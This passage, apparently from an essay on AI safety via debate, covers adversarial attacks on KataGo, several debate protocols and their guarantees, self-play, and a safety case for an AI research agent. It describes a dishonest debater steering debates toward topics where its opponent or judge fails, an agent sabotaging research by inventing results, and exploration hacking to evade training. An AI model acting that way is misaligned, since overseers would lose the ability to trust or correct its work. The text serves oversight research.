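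Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others on later networks. They trained a new adversary against each defended program. The table gives the win rates of the cyclic attacks, which all exploit rings of stones.

| Version of KataGo | Attack wins against 4,096 visits | Attack wins against more search |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
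| Retrained on rings, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) |
| Retrained on rings, December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| Retrained on rings, May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% (65,536) |

These figures show only that a successful attack exists. They are not a ranking of the defences, because each row has a different attacker and some attackers trained for longer than others.

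KataGo's developers added positions from the attack on the December 2023 network to its training, and the attack's win rate against 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) against the May 2024 network, which brought its win rate to 56% against 65,536 visits. The extra training was less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 GPU-days that had gone into the network, or 9% counting all the adversary's earlier training. Tseng and colleagues also put the original adversary's training at 10% of KataGo's instead of 14%, because they estimated that KataGo had used more compute.

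One new attack, which did not involve rings, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo played as if it could take one stone back, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position of the whole board, made this illegal. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, KataGo's developer said that the exact version of this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The network's predictions in the trap did not change when he changed the rule, much as the network in Dasgupta's simulation ignored the starting odds. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so extra search fixes it much more easily than it fixes rings.

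The second defence lasted nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. With at least 16 visits a move, the final network could usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but after one more round of training, the adversary achieved the win rates in the table. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never seen the intermediate networks, with 5% of the compute used to train the defended network. This adversary won 81% of games when the network used 512 visits a move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The nine rounds of training had therefore made at least some attacks much less effective against a program that searches.

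Finding these attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and learning to resist them took 282, which would favour the defender if there were only a few attacks to find. But KataGo's developer points out that rings differ in size, number of liberties, contents and many other respects, so the number of combinations is enormous. What KataGo has learned from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to these combinations, whereas a person who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all.

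The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and gradually combines them, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program was about as strong as the best human players, but an adversary still won 78% of games against it. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the program had 512 visits. The vulnerability also grew as the transformer became stronger through self-play. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design is not the cause. They suspect self-play is, since playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that those copies don't tend to create.

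A design that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks has done better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), it reduced an adversary program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. How much protection this represents depends on whether the adversary had a chance to adapt, since KataGo's retrained networks also did well against adversaries that had not adapted.

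KataGo adopted a transformer-based design in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that the new network makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. There seems to be no published test of whether it resists an adversary trained against it. Defences have made KataGo harder to exploit, but nobody has shown that the weakness is gone.

### What carries over to debate

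A coder who steers every debate toward an unusual storage engine is using the same strategy as the adversary, which steers Go games toward rings. KataGo's vulnerability to this strategy was not apparent from its strength in ordinary games. The adversary's low rank also suggests that a dishonest debater would not need to be good at debating in general, as long as it knew one subject on which its opponent's intuition fails.

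Finding that weakness, however, took the adversary more than 2,200 GPU-days of training, with unlimited access to a copy of an opponent that never changed. A tenth of the compute that goes into a large language model would be far too much to use on winning a single debate, although an attacker could spread it over many. In debate training, both debaters would also keep learning, so a weakness might disappear before the dishonest debater had finished exploiting it.

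If both debaters are copies of one model, the dishonest copy may have trouble finding the gaps it shares with its opponent. Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from KataGo's weights instead of random ones, and it made no progress in 50 million training steps. They could not rule out that it would have improved with more training. Still, this is some evidence that a system's intuition is a poor guide to where that intuition is wrong. This evidence doesn't apply to questions that the model correctly predicts it can't answer.

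Go also has no judge and no honest side. Both programs are only trying to win, and the rules determine the winner, so neither has to persuade anyone. In a debate, the judge could help or hurt an honest debater. The judge might become suspicious of a coder who always ends up talking about storage engines, but might also believe a confident false claim.

A debater can also say that it doesn't know, while KataGo has to choose a move and always estimates its chance of winning. A reviewer that admits ignorance about the storage engine at least avoids misleading the judge, and can ask for more computation. But it must first notice that the question is unfamiliar. KataGo's estimates showed no doubt about the rings, and a reviewer whose intuition failed in the same way would confidently attack the wrong claim.

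## Debate rules that spare the honest side from solving every subquestion

The reviewer in the storage engine debate knows that the code has a bug but still loses, because the rules require it to identify which of the coder's ten claims is false. Several newer protocols require less of the honest side. How well each one works against steering depends on who picks the subquestion, what the honest debater must compute, which questions the guarantee covers, and what happens when a subquestion is unfamiliar.

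### Writing out the whole argument

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out its entire computation in steps that a person could judge, without using subquestions. The other points to a step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has *T* steps, the honest debater does work on the order of *T* log *T*, while the number of human judgments is constant regardless of *T*. For a million steps, this is roughly 20 million steps of work and, in the simplest version, one judgment. The guarantee applies to each question separately and holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation.

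Steering doesn't help here because the honest side already has to do the maximum amount of work. In code review, the coder would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. It would have to explain date handling as fully as crash recovery, so intuition about date handling would save it very little work. The debaters still need some intuition to predict what a person would say about each small step.

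People don't always give the same judgment, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it, the first debater reports a probability for the outcome of each step. If the second debater accepts the probability, a random draw settles the step and the debate moves on. Otherwise, the second debater stops the debate and disputes the probability. This version suits computations whose final result doesn't change much when these probabilities are slightly off. A similar condition limits the later protocols.

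After training, the debate runs without a judge, and users trust the first debater's answer unless the second objects. This is a weakness on unfamiliar questions, because users can't tell whether a silent debater missed a flaw or there was none to find.

### Challenging a fresh copy

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes keeping subquestions but letting the reviewer test whether the coder can really answer them.

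1. The coder writes its argument, including its answers to the hard subquestions.
2. The reviewer either attacks one of those answers as usual or makes up a new question of the same kind, to which it secretly knows the answer.
3. A fresh copy of the coder, which hasn't seen the debate, receives the new question.
4. If the copy can't answer, the reviewer may continue the debate on the new question, where it has the advantage. If the copy does answer, the reviewer must attack one of the original claims.

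This works well for the dispute about prime factors. The reviewer can choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask the copy about the product, whose factors only the reviewer knows.

The method works only if the reviewer can produce questions with known answers and the copy can't tell them from the questions that come up in real debates. For some problems, the reviewer can't produce such questions. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input unpredictably. If every puzzle is to find a string *w* that, hashed together with a given string *x*, produces the same fixed target, the reviewer can't make a solved example, because finding even one matching pair is hard. But if each puzzle can have its own target, the reviewer can choose *x* and *w* at random and use their hash as the target.

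For the storage engine, the reviewer could write a small engine itself, so that it knew the order of the writes. But the copy would probably recognise it as a toy, and the reviewer doesn't know enough to write a realistic one. The challenge is therefore hardest to use on unfamiliar subjects, where the reviewer needs it most.

A commenter on the post asked what would happen if the copy said "I don't know" to every such question. According to the reply, this would count against the coder only if the new questions were about as hard as the disputed ones, and nobody knew how to define this similarity usefully. The reply also mentioned a different protocol with better properties, presumably prover-estimator debate.

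### Probabilities in place of a solution

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the coder is the prover, Alice, and the reviewer is the estimator, Bob. An honest reviewer only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. Alice says whether the opening claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a small initial reward that depends on how far Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
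2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. These probabilities together imply a probability for the claim they came from.
4. If the implied probability differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses. If she said "about right", she gets nothing.
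5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues on it for higher stakes.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the current claim is true, and this verdict replaces the implied probability in the scoring.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. Alice fully controls the topic, because she both writes the subclaims and chooses among them. In the earlier protocols, her opponent chose which claim to pursue.

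This control doesn't help her if she is bluffing about something she doesn't know. Suppose that exactly one of her ten claims about the storage engine is false and that neither side has any idea which. Bob gives the first claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks it and the judge then checks it, her reward is

stake × direction × (outcome − 0.9),

where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the direction is +1 if she said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 of the stake nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 of it one time out of ten, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" reverses the signs, and the average is still zero. To profit, she would have to know more than Bob about which claim is false.

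Bob's estimates also have to be consistent with his view that the argument as a whole is wrong. If he gave each of the ten claims an independent 90% chance of being true, he would imply a 35% chance that all ten were true, although he knows that at least one is false. The protocol therefore lets each estimate depend on the answers to earlier subclaims. Bob can say that if the first nine claims are true, the tenth must be false, which makes the probability that all ten are true zero.

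A reviewer that can't find the flaw therefore only has to report accurately how uncertain it is. The paper proves that for any given prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. This estimator may use Alice's strategy as a subroutine, so it can work out anything about storage engines that she can.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but this refers to how the required computation grows as questions get longer. The bound in the proof contains a factor of 2<sup>2*q*</sup>, because Bob has to consider every combination of answers to the *q* subclaims. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a million. The main theorem needs a much larger *q*, and with typical settings the factor has thousands of digits. A trained model might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't show that the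 protocol is practical.

The proof also shows that a suitable estimator exists without providing a way to find it. It builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, and each correction requires knowing the truth. Training would have to find the estimator, but in experiments reported in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), training led to degenerate strategies instead.

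### What an honest prover needs

When the opening claim is true and Alice is honest, Bob is the dishonest side. He can't steer the debate, because he doesn't write the subclaims or choose among them. His main dishonest strategy is to give probabilities he knows are wrong.

The growing stakes protect Alice from this. If Bob lies about the opening claim, he has to keep lying to stay consistent, and the judge's verdict exposes him in the last round. Alice's strategy is to follow the subclaim where Bob is furthest from the truth. She may lose points along the way, but the stakes rise so quickly that she wins them back when he returns to the truth or reaches the judge.

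The rate of increase depends on two parameters, ε and ρ. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, each round's stake is 80 times the previous one. In the round where Bob's lie collapses, Alice gains at least 5% of that round's stake on average, while her losses from all earlier rounds total at most about 1.3% of it.

Bob can avoid being caught if he spreads his lie across enough subclaims. Suppose the main claim is true only if all of 100 subclaims are true, and all of them are. Bob can say the main claim has a 13% chance of being true and rate each subclaim at 98%, since 0.98<sup>100</sup> is about 0.13. His estimates are consistent, and he is wrong by only two percentage points on each subclaim, so Alice has no large error to pursue among them.

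Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one in which small errors about the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing every subclaim's probability by less than ε changes the conclusion's probability by less than ρε. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, errors of less than ten percentage points must move the conclusion by less than five. If the conclusion holds when at least two of three subclaims are true, lowering each subclaim's probability from 100% to 90% lowers the conclusion's probability to 97.2%, so the argument is stable. If the conclusion needs all three, its probability falls to 72.9%, and the argument is not stable.

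Stability also explains why the debate needn't search the whole tree of subclaims. Errors smaller than ε have little effect, so the size of the search depends on 1/ε rather than *q*. With *q* = 100 subclaims per claim, three levels and ε = 0.1, the search size is about 10<sup>3</sup> = 1,000 instead of 100<sup>3</sup> = 1,000,000.

An honest prover can make an unstable argument stable by taking majority votes at every level, if it has enough independent evidence for each basic claim. With three levels and five inputs to each vote, each basic claim needs 5<sup>3</sup> = 125 independent pieces of support. The protocol cannot check that they are independent, so somebody has to establish this in another way. For the storage engine, the documentation and source code comments might look like two independent pieces of evidence, but the same programmer may have written both and made the same mistake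 in each.

### Where the training distribution comes in

Training draws opening questions from the distribution μ. The soundness theorem says that for any fixed prover, there is an estimator such that

Alice's average reward ≤ (share of questions from μ that she answers correctly)/*n* + η,

where *n* is the length of the question in bits and η is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computation. A prover who is always right and has stable arguments can earn about 1/*n* per debate. One who is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.8/*n* plus η, so lying on a fifth of all questions is costly.

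Rare questions have little effect on this average, as on other averages over μ. A prover who lies only when crash recovery is the opening topic, which happens in one debate out of a million, loses at most a millionth of the available reward, and η can easily be larger than that. Under the paper's other main theorem, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions from μ correctly at equilibrium. With ε = 0.01, that is more than 96%, so she could still answer every question about crash recovery incorrectly.

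The theorem does cover unfamiliar subquestions when the opening question is ordinary. Suppose Alice always turns the debate to a storage engine because she is hiding a bug. The theorem averages over opening questions and lets her choose any subclaims, so for a prover who steers this way, there is an estimator who keeps her average reward low. Because the guarantee is an average, it provides little assurance about individual rare questions.

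However, the proof constructs Bob only after Alice's strategy is fixed, so the result concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds. This order matters because the distribution of subquestions in later rounds depends on how Alice argues, so an estimator that is accurate on one prover's subquestions may be badly wrong on another's.

For example, suppose that earlier provers mentioned storage engines only after checking the code, and 95% of their claims were true. Bob learns to give such claims a 95% probability. Then a new prover starts bluffing, and only half of its claims are true. If the debate reaches the judge, Alice can say that Bob's estimate is too high and gain 0.45 of the stake on average (0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05). An estimator exists that would prevent this, but Bob must first learn to match it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues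 recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, because a new steering tactic can work until he catches up.

The theorem also requires a single honest prover that can answer the opening question and every subquestion in the decomposition, on all but a small share of μ. For the equilibrium result, the permitted share is ε/(4*n*), or 2.5 questions in a million when ε = 0.01 and the question is 1,000 bits long. Bob can report his uncertainty about an unfamiliar subclaim, but an honest Alice still has to find the answer or choose an argument that avoids the subclaim.

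### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes praised the theory in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She later added that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. In her view, the problem was always completeness. Distrusting every argument that might be obfuscated can stop dishonest obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects honest arguments that have the same form.

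She suggests that a better protocol would distinguish cases where the debaters would quickly know which branch contained a flaw, if there was one, from cases where they wouldn't. They would know for a mathematical proof whose concepts they understand well, but not for the intervals that might contain a prime factor. A judge could then trust some honest arguments that are long and unstable, because the debaters have a faster way of checking them.

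Barnes points out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including ordinary proofs. Even if a prover knows by intuition that all 100 steps of a proof are correct, her argument is unstable because one wrong step would ruin it, so she gets little credit for that knowledge in prover-estimator debate. The protocol protects an honest reviewer whose intuition has failed, partly by excluding arguments that an honest prover's intuition could have supported.

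Irving agreed with her first comment and replied that his team hoped to run more debates with human participants and to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. In a separate reply, he said the method needs stable arguments, arguments that are compact enough, and a prover that knows the answers to its own claims. No one yet knows how many real questions meet all three conditions. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments.

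### Sampling subclaims or rejecting the argument

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same class of problems without averaging over μ. Bob now only needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, not estimate how likely each one is. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining answers, such as a majority vote.

1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must lead to her stated conclusion under the agreed rule, or she loses.
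2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in her answers. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on it.
4. After *d* levels, the judge answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches.

(The limit ρ here is a different quantity from the ρ in the definition of stability.)

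Suppose a claim about a statistical method counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says two thirds of them, 66 papers, do. If the claim is actually false, at most 49 papers are sound and support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without having read any of them, and have at least a 17/66 chance, slightly more than one in four, of picking one she is wrong about.

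If each of those papers leads to another vote among 99 subclaims, and each of those to another, the tree has 99<sup>3</sup> = 970,299 endpoints. Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of staying on a false claim at each level, so he has at least a 1 in 64 (4<sup>3</sup>) chance of catching a lie in each run. The chance that he catches it at least once is about 63% after 64 independent runs and about 99% after 300. If the judge is always right, an honest Alice never loses a run, so a single loss shows that she was wrong.

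But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one mistake would reverse the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol instead lets him reject the argument as too sensitive.

The measure of sensitivity is called *fractional block sensitivity*. Give each subclaim *i* a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> of zero or more, so that for every set *S* of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion,

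Σ<sub>*i*∈*S*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1.

The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight. In the first example, Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. In the second, each of the 50 papers can change the result by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. If a conclusion requires all ten claims about a storage engine to be true, the sensitivity is 10.

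Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all her false answers would change it, so those answers have a combined weight of at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false answer. Over *d* levels, his chance of catching her is at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>.

This proof doesn't depend on the training distribution, so it holds for a question about crash recovery that appears once in a million debates as well as for a common question about dates. It doesn't depend on Alice's tactics either, because Bob follows the same procedure even when she invents a new way to steer the debate. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both sides, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the opponent does.

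The coder's ten claims about the storage engine therefore no longer work as a trap. If the limit is 4, an argument that needs all ten to be true loses at once, and the reviewer doesn't have to examine the engine. But an honest coder who makes the same argument also loses. Recovery from a power failure may require every step to be right, so a majority vote among the steps would be the wrong rule. The honest coder would need another kind of argument, such as one based on many separate tests. Alternatively, the developers could raise the limit to 10, but that would leave Bob with a 1 in 10 chance at each level, no better than choosing one of the ten claims at random.

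### What remains for the honest prover and the judge

The rules spare an honest Alice much less work than an honest Bob. The completeness theorem requires her to be able to answer the question at every point in the tree, because she can't know which branch Bob will choose. In the example with 99 subclaims, she gives 297 answers over three levels. A run takes her 297 units of computation if intuition supplies each answer for 1 unit, as in the earlier illustration, but 297,000 if each answer needs 1,000 units of fresh computation.

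A dishonest Bob can also make this worse. The theorem covers any strategy of his, so he may ignore the sampling probabilities and always pick the subclaim that leads to the least familiar material. He can't introduce a topic that is absent from Alice's tree, so her best defence is to choose an argument whose branches all involve only material she knows. A model arguing honestly about an unusual storage engine may have no such argument.

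Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. Suppose that the sensitivity is at least ρ at every point of a tree with *d* levels, and that each endpoint poses a different question to the judge. Any checker that reaches the wrong conclusion with a probability of at most *e* then needs at least

(1 − 2*e*)ρ<sup>*d*</sup>

human judgments. For ρ = 4, three levels and a 10% error rate, this is at least 52. The bound holds even if the checker sees the whole tree, can question Alice freely and has an honest Bob's help. With fewer questions, it will probably miss some set of false answers large enough to change the conclusion.

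The bound assumes that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn the answer to a question is to ask it. A trained debater may do better because it has learned patterns that connect one judgment to another. For example, a reviewer that has seen thousands of disputes about dates can go straight to the suspicious claim instead of sampling. On an unfamiliar subject, the debater has no such patterns, so the bound is probably more realistic. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

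The theory also defines the judge's final answers as correct, but real judges make mistakes. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice has about a 47% chance of losing at least one of 64 runs, so a single loss no longer proves that she was wrong. The judges would have to compare loss rates instead. An honest Alice would lose about 1% of runs and a dishonest one who is hard to catch about 2.5%, so distinguishing them reliably would take several hundred runs. More runs don't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time, as might happen if a question about the storage engine is as unfamiliar to the judge as it is to the debaters.

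### Checking without an opponent

Chen and colleagues remove the second debater. In their protocols, a single prover does the computation, and the judge checks a small random sample of the human judgments it relied on. This works if the computation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same even when a small share of those judgments is wrong. If more than 10% of the judgments must be wrong to change the result, 30 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error when the result has been changed. The prover must first commit to its answers through a kind of digital fingerprint, so that it can't change them after seeing which ones the judge will check.

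The prover has no opponent, so a dishonest debater can't steer an honest one or force it to respond. But the prover has to carry out the whole computation, including both familiar and unfamiliar parts, and the computation must be laid out in advance. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can work for all computations. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Like applying the same heuristic three times, this doesn't correct errors that share a cause.

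The four debate protocols differ as follows.

| Protocol | Who picks the subquestion | What the honest side computes | What the guarantee covers | On an unfamiliar subquestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | The opponent picks one written step | The whole human-checkable argument | Each question | No extra cost, because everything is already written out |
| Fresh-copy challenge | The reviewer | New questions with known answers | No general proof | The reviewer may be unable to write a realistic question |
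| Prover-estimator debate | The prover | Prover: answers; estimator: probabilities | An average over μ, with an estimator built for one fixed prover | The estimator reports uncertainty; the prover needs the answer |
| Sensitivity-based debate | The second debater, at random if honest | Prover: answers; second debater: sampling probabilities | Each question that has a sufficiently insensitive argument | The second debater samples as usual; the prover needs the answer |

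## Whether further training can make the unfamiliar questions familiar

Even under the newer debate rules, an honest prover needs an answer to every subquestion it raises. Another remedy is to keep training the debaters until questions about storage engines are as familiar to them as questions about dates.

### The self-play argument

In self-play, a model trains by debating copies of itself. If a debater wins by steering toward storage engines, training rewards that move, and more debates turn to the topic. Subquestions about storage engines then make up a larger share of the training distribution μ, so the honest debater gets the practice it lacked. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this process, in which improving agents set each other ever harder problems, an autocurriculum.

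Steering could have a strong effect. By the earlier figures, a reviewer meets crash recovery only ten times in ten million questions, so learning it isn't worthwhile. If steering brings the topic into one question in ten, the reviewer meets it a million times, and learning it saves about 990 million units. The pressure to be right also grows, because correcting every mistake about crash recovery can then lower the average error by up to ten percentage points.

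The honest side has to win some of these debates, though, because a model learns from its rewards. A reviewer that guesses among the coder's ten claims wins about a hundred debates in a thousand. If it has to guess correctly at six such levels, it will almost certainly win none, and training will reward only the coder's bluff. Developers could run fresh computation in some training debates, so that the reviewer finds the flaw often enough to learn what such flaws look like.

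The judge also has to reward the right side. The survey warns that once debaters become more capable than their judge, training may reinforce errors that the judge finds plausible. It adds that developers currently use self-play mainly to generate training data for weaker models.

### Too many subjects, and always a next one

There may be too many subjects to learn. Suppose that 100,000 subjects are as obscure as crash recovery and that each takes 10 million units to learn. Learning them all would take a trillion units. A developer who has only a tenth of that can cover 10,000 subjects. The coder needs only one of the 90,000 that remain.

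This exaggerates the problem if the subjects overlap. A reviewer that has practised on fifty storage engines can probably review a fifty-first, so the number of separate skills matters more than the number of subjects. Nobody knows how many skills debate requires. Go gives some reason for pessimism, because KataGo kept losing to new ring attacks after retraining on rings, even though a person would consider rings a single subject.

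A dishonest coder can also switch to a new subject when it stops winning on the current one. If the reviewer loses 5,000 debates while learning each subject, it will lose 50 million while learning 10,000 subjects. The reviewer also stops practising a subject when the coder abandons it, and may forget enough for the coder to return to it later.

Even if further training eventually makes the unfamiliar questions familiar, it corrects a mistake only after the honest side has lost a debate because of it. Such a loss wastes some computation during training, but after release it may mean that faulty code goes into use.

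### Training that continues after release

In their 2025 safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, accept that some corrections will come late. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an agent that does AI research for an AI company in an offline data centre. Staff send it questions, and it works for perhaps 12 hours before returning something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing results.

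The debaters continue to assess every answer and action throughout this work, and the company retrains the model every *k* steps with the same rewards as before. A version of the model trained as a checker then debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

The safety argument rests on four claims: training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies, debaters who play those strategies are rarely wrong, their error rate doesn't drift far during use, and the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. Unfamiliar questions could make the third claim false, and continued training is meant to prevent that.

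This works only in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most value that any single decision can lose, *k* the number of decisions before the next retraining, and *T* the total number of decisions. (This ρ has nothing to do with the ones in the debate protocols.) The setting is low-stakes if ρ*k* is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the system can then achieve a total value that falls short of an aligned system's by at most an amount of order

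ρ*k*√*T*.

Suppose a bad decision wastes at most an hour of work and the company retrains after every 100 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the loss over a million decisions is at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 hours, or six minutes per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most a million hours, or 36 seconds per decision. The average loss per decision shrinks toward zero as the number of decisions grows, even though the total keeps growing.

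Real training objectives are imperfect, so Buhl and colleagues add a term of order ρε′*T*, where ε′ is the error rate that remains when the debaters play close to their best. If ε′ is 1%, this adds another 36 seconds per decision, and longer training doesn't reduce that part of the average.

The bound is no help when one error is ruinous. If a single faulty change could destroy the only copy of a company's records, ρ is as large as everything at stake. Retraining after every decision wouldn't prevent this, because the first bad decision would already have caused the whole loss. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails here. One approach they hope will work in such settings is to run debates on many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. For the storage engine, that would help only if the debate reached the right answer to an unfamiliar question the first time.

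Unfamiliar questions cause trouble even in a low-stakes setting, because errors on them come in clusters. To rule out sabotage, a developer would compare the number of bad actions it requires with the number that the error rate predicts. Suppose each paper takes 10,000 actions and sabotage requires 500 bad ones. An error rate of 0.1% predicts an average of ten bad actions per paper, well below 500, but the agent would have the same error rate if it got 999 papers completely right and one paper, on a subject it doesn't know, completely wrong.

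The argument also assumes that a model that could win by steering will do so during training, where the honest side can learn from it. A model might instead engage in *exploration hacking*, avoiding a rewarding strategy so that training doesn't change how it uses that strategy. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that this isn't happening and don't yet know how to get it. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it, much as the Go researchers trained their adversary against a frozen KataGo.

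They worry that some truths are knowable only through learned heuristics. They also worry that even where a step-by-step argument exists, training may take a very long time to find it, because it might be hard to turn a model's intuitive knowledge into explicit reasoning.

### How many mistakes before the debaters have learned

The self-play argument assumes that the honest side eventually stops losing. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study when this is true. They complain that earlier theory covered who wins when both sides play well but not how the debaters learn to play.

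They also dispute the usual account of why an AI system would know more than its judge. In the early theory, debaters could solve problems too hard for any fast algorithm. But all physical computers probably face much the same limits, so even a very capable system is unlikely to solve the worst cases. When a system seems to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned something about which cases occur in the world. If so, an AI system's advantage depends on the question resembling what it has learned from, and a debater can remove that advantage by moving the debate to unfamiliar questions.

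Their model has no fixed training distribution. In each round, the environment can pose any question, a debater called the Proposer answers it, and the two debaters exchange arguments. The debaters then see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer. They know a set of rules that the judge might be using, but not which one the judge is using. A round counts as a mistake if the Proposer's answer is wrong.

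The main quantity is the *debate learning dimension*, *d*, which is the largest number of mistakes that the environment can force on the best cooperating debaters, over any number of rounds, if they don't choose at random and the judge always follows the real rule. If all storage engines ordered their writes in the same unknown way, one verdict might settle the question for every engine, so *d* could be 1 and self-play could cure steering. If every engine had its own unrelated order, each new engine could cause another mistake, so *d* would have no limit and self-play could not cure steering.

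Learning also depends on the opponent. In one of the paper's examples, the Proposer answers a single question with two possible answers and backs its choice with either a strong or a weak argument. The strong argument makes the judge see the truth whatever the opponent replies, while the weak one lets the opponent's reply decide the verdict. A quarter of the time, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the opponent doesn't challenge this, the Proposer wins, has no reason to change, and stays wrong forever. An opponent that always argues for the other answer limits the expected number of mistakes to 1.5. Two copies of a model that know equally little about storage engines could easily leave each other's false claims unchallenged.

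Yet opposition can also prevent learning. In another example, the debaters start out knowing that the answer to every numbered question is no, and only have to learn the answer to one special question. The Proposer must guess a hidden bit to be sure of winning on a numbered question, and the bit differs from question to question, so a determined opponent beats it half the time. Lechner and colleagues require each opposed debater only to make its worst case as good as possible. A Proposer that loses half its rounds meets this standard, so it can keep getting the special question wrong in half of all rounds. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they learn the answer to the special question from a single verdict.

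This is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it may seem, because a Proposer that learned from its rewards would change its answer to the special question after repeatedly losing on it. Cooperation also depends on both debaters trying to find the right answer, which competition is supposed to make them do.

A fallible judge is a more serious problem. Let *k* now be the number of rounds in which the judge gives a wrong verdict. For every *d*, Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which even cooperating debaters make on the order of *dk* mistakes. In ordinary online learning, the learner is shown an answer after each round. If *k* of those answers are false and the rest are correct, it can keep its mistakes to about *k* + √(*kL*) + *L*, where *L* corresponds to *d*.

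Suppose that *d* and *L* are both 20 and that 1,000 of 100,000 verdicts are wrong. Ignoring constant factors, the ordinary learner makes about 1,160 mistakes, an error rate of just over 1%, and the debaters make about 20,000, or 20%. Lechner and colleagues also give a learning method that makes at most 16*dk* mistakes on average, but in this example that limit is higher than the number of rounds.

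These are worst cases, in which the wrong verdicts fall where they do the most harm. But a dishonest debater has a strong incentive to steer toward subjects on which the judge is unreliable. If storage engines are one of those subjects, as they may well be, more training debates about them would also produce more wrong verdicts to learn from.

### Letting people decide what carries over

In self-play, the network itself determines how its experience with date bugs affects its answers about storage engines. Paul Christiano's proposed method, *learning the prior*, leaves this step to people. Barnes and Christiano mention it as a possible way to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each answer through debate.

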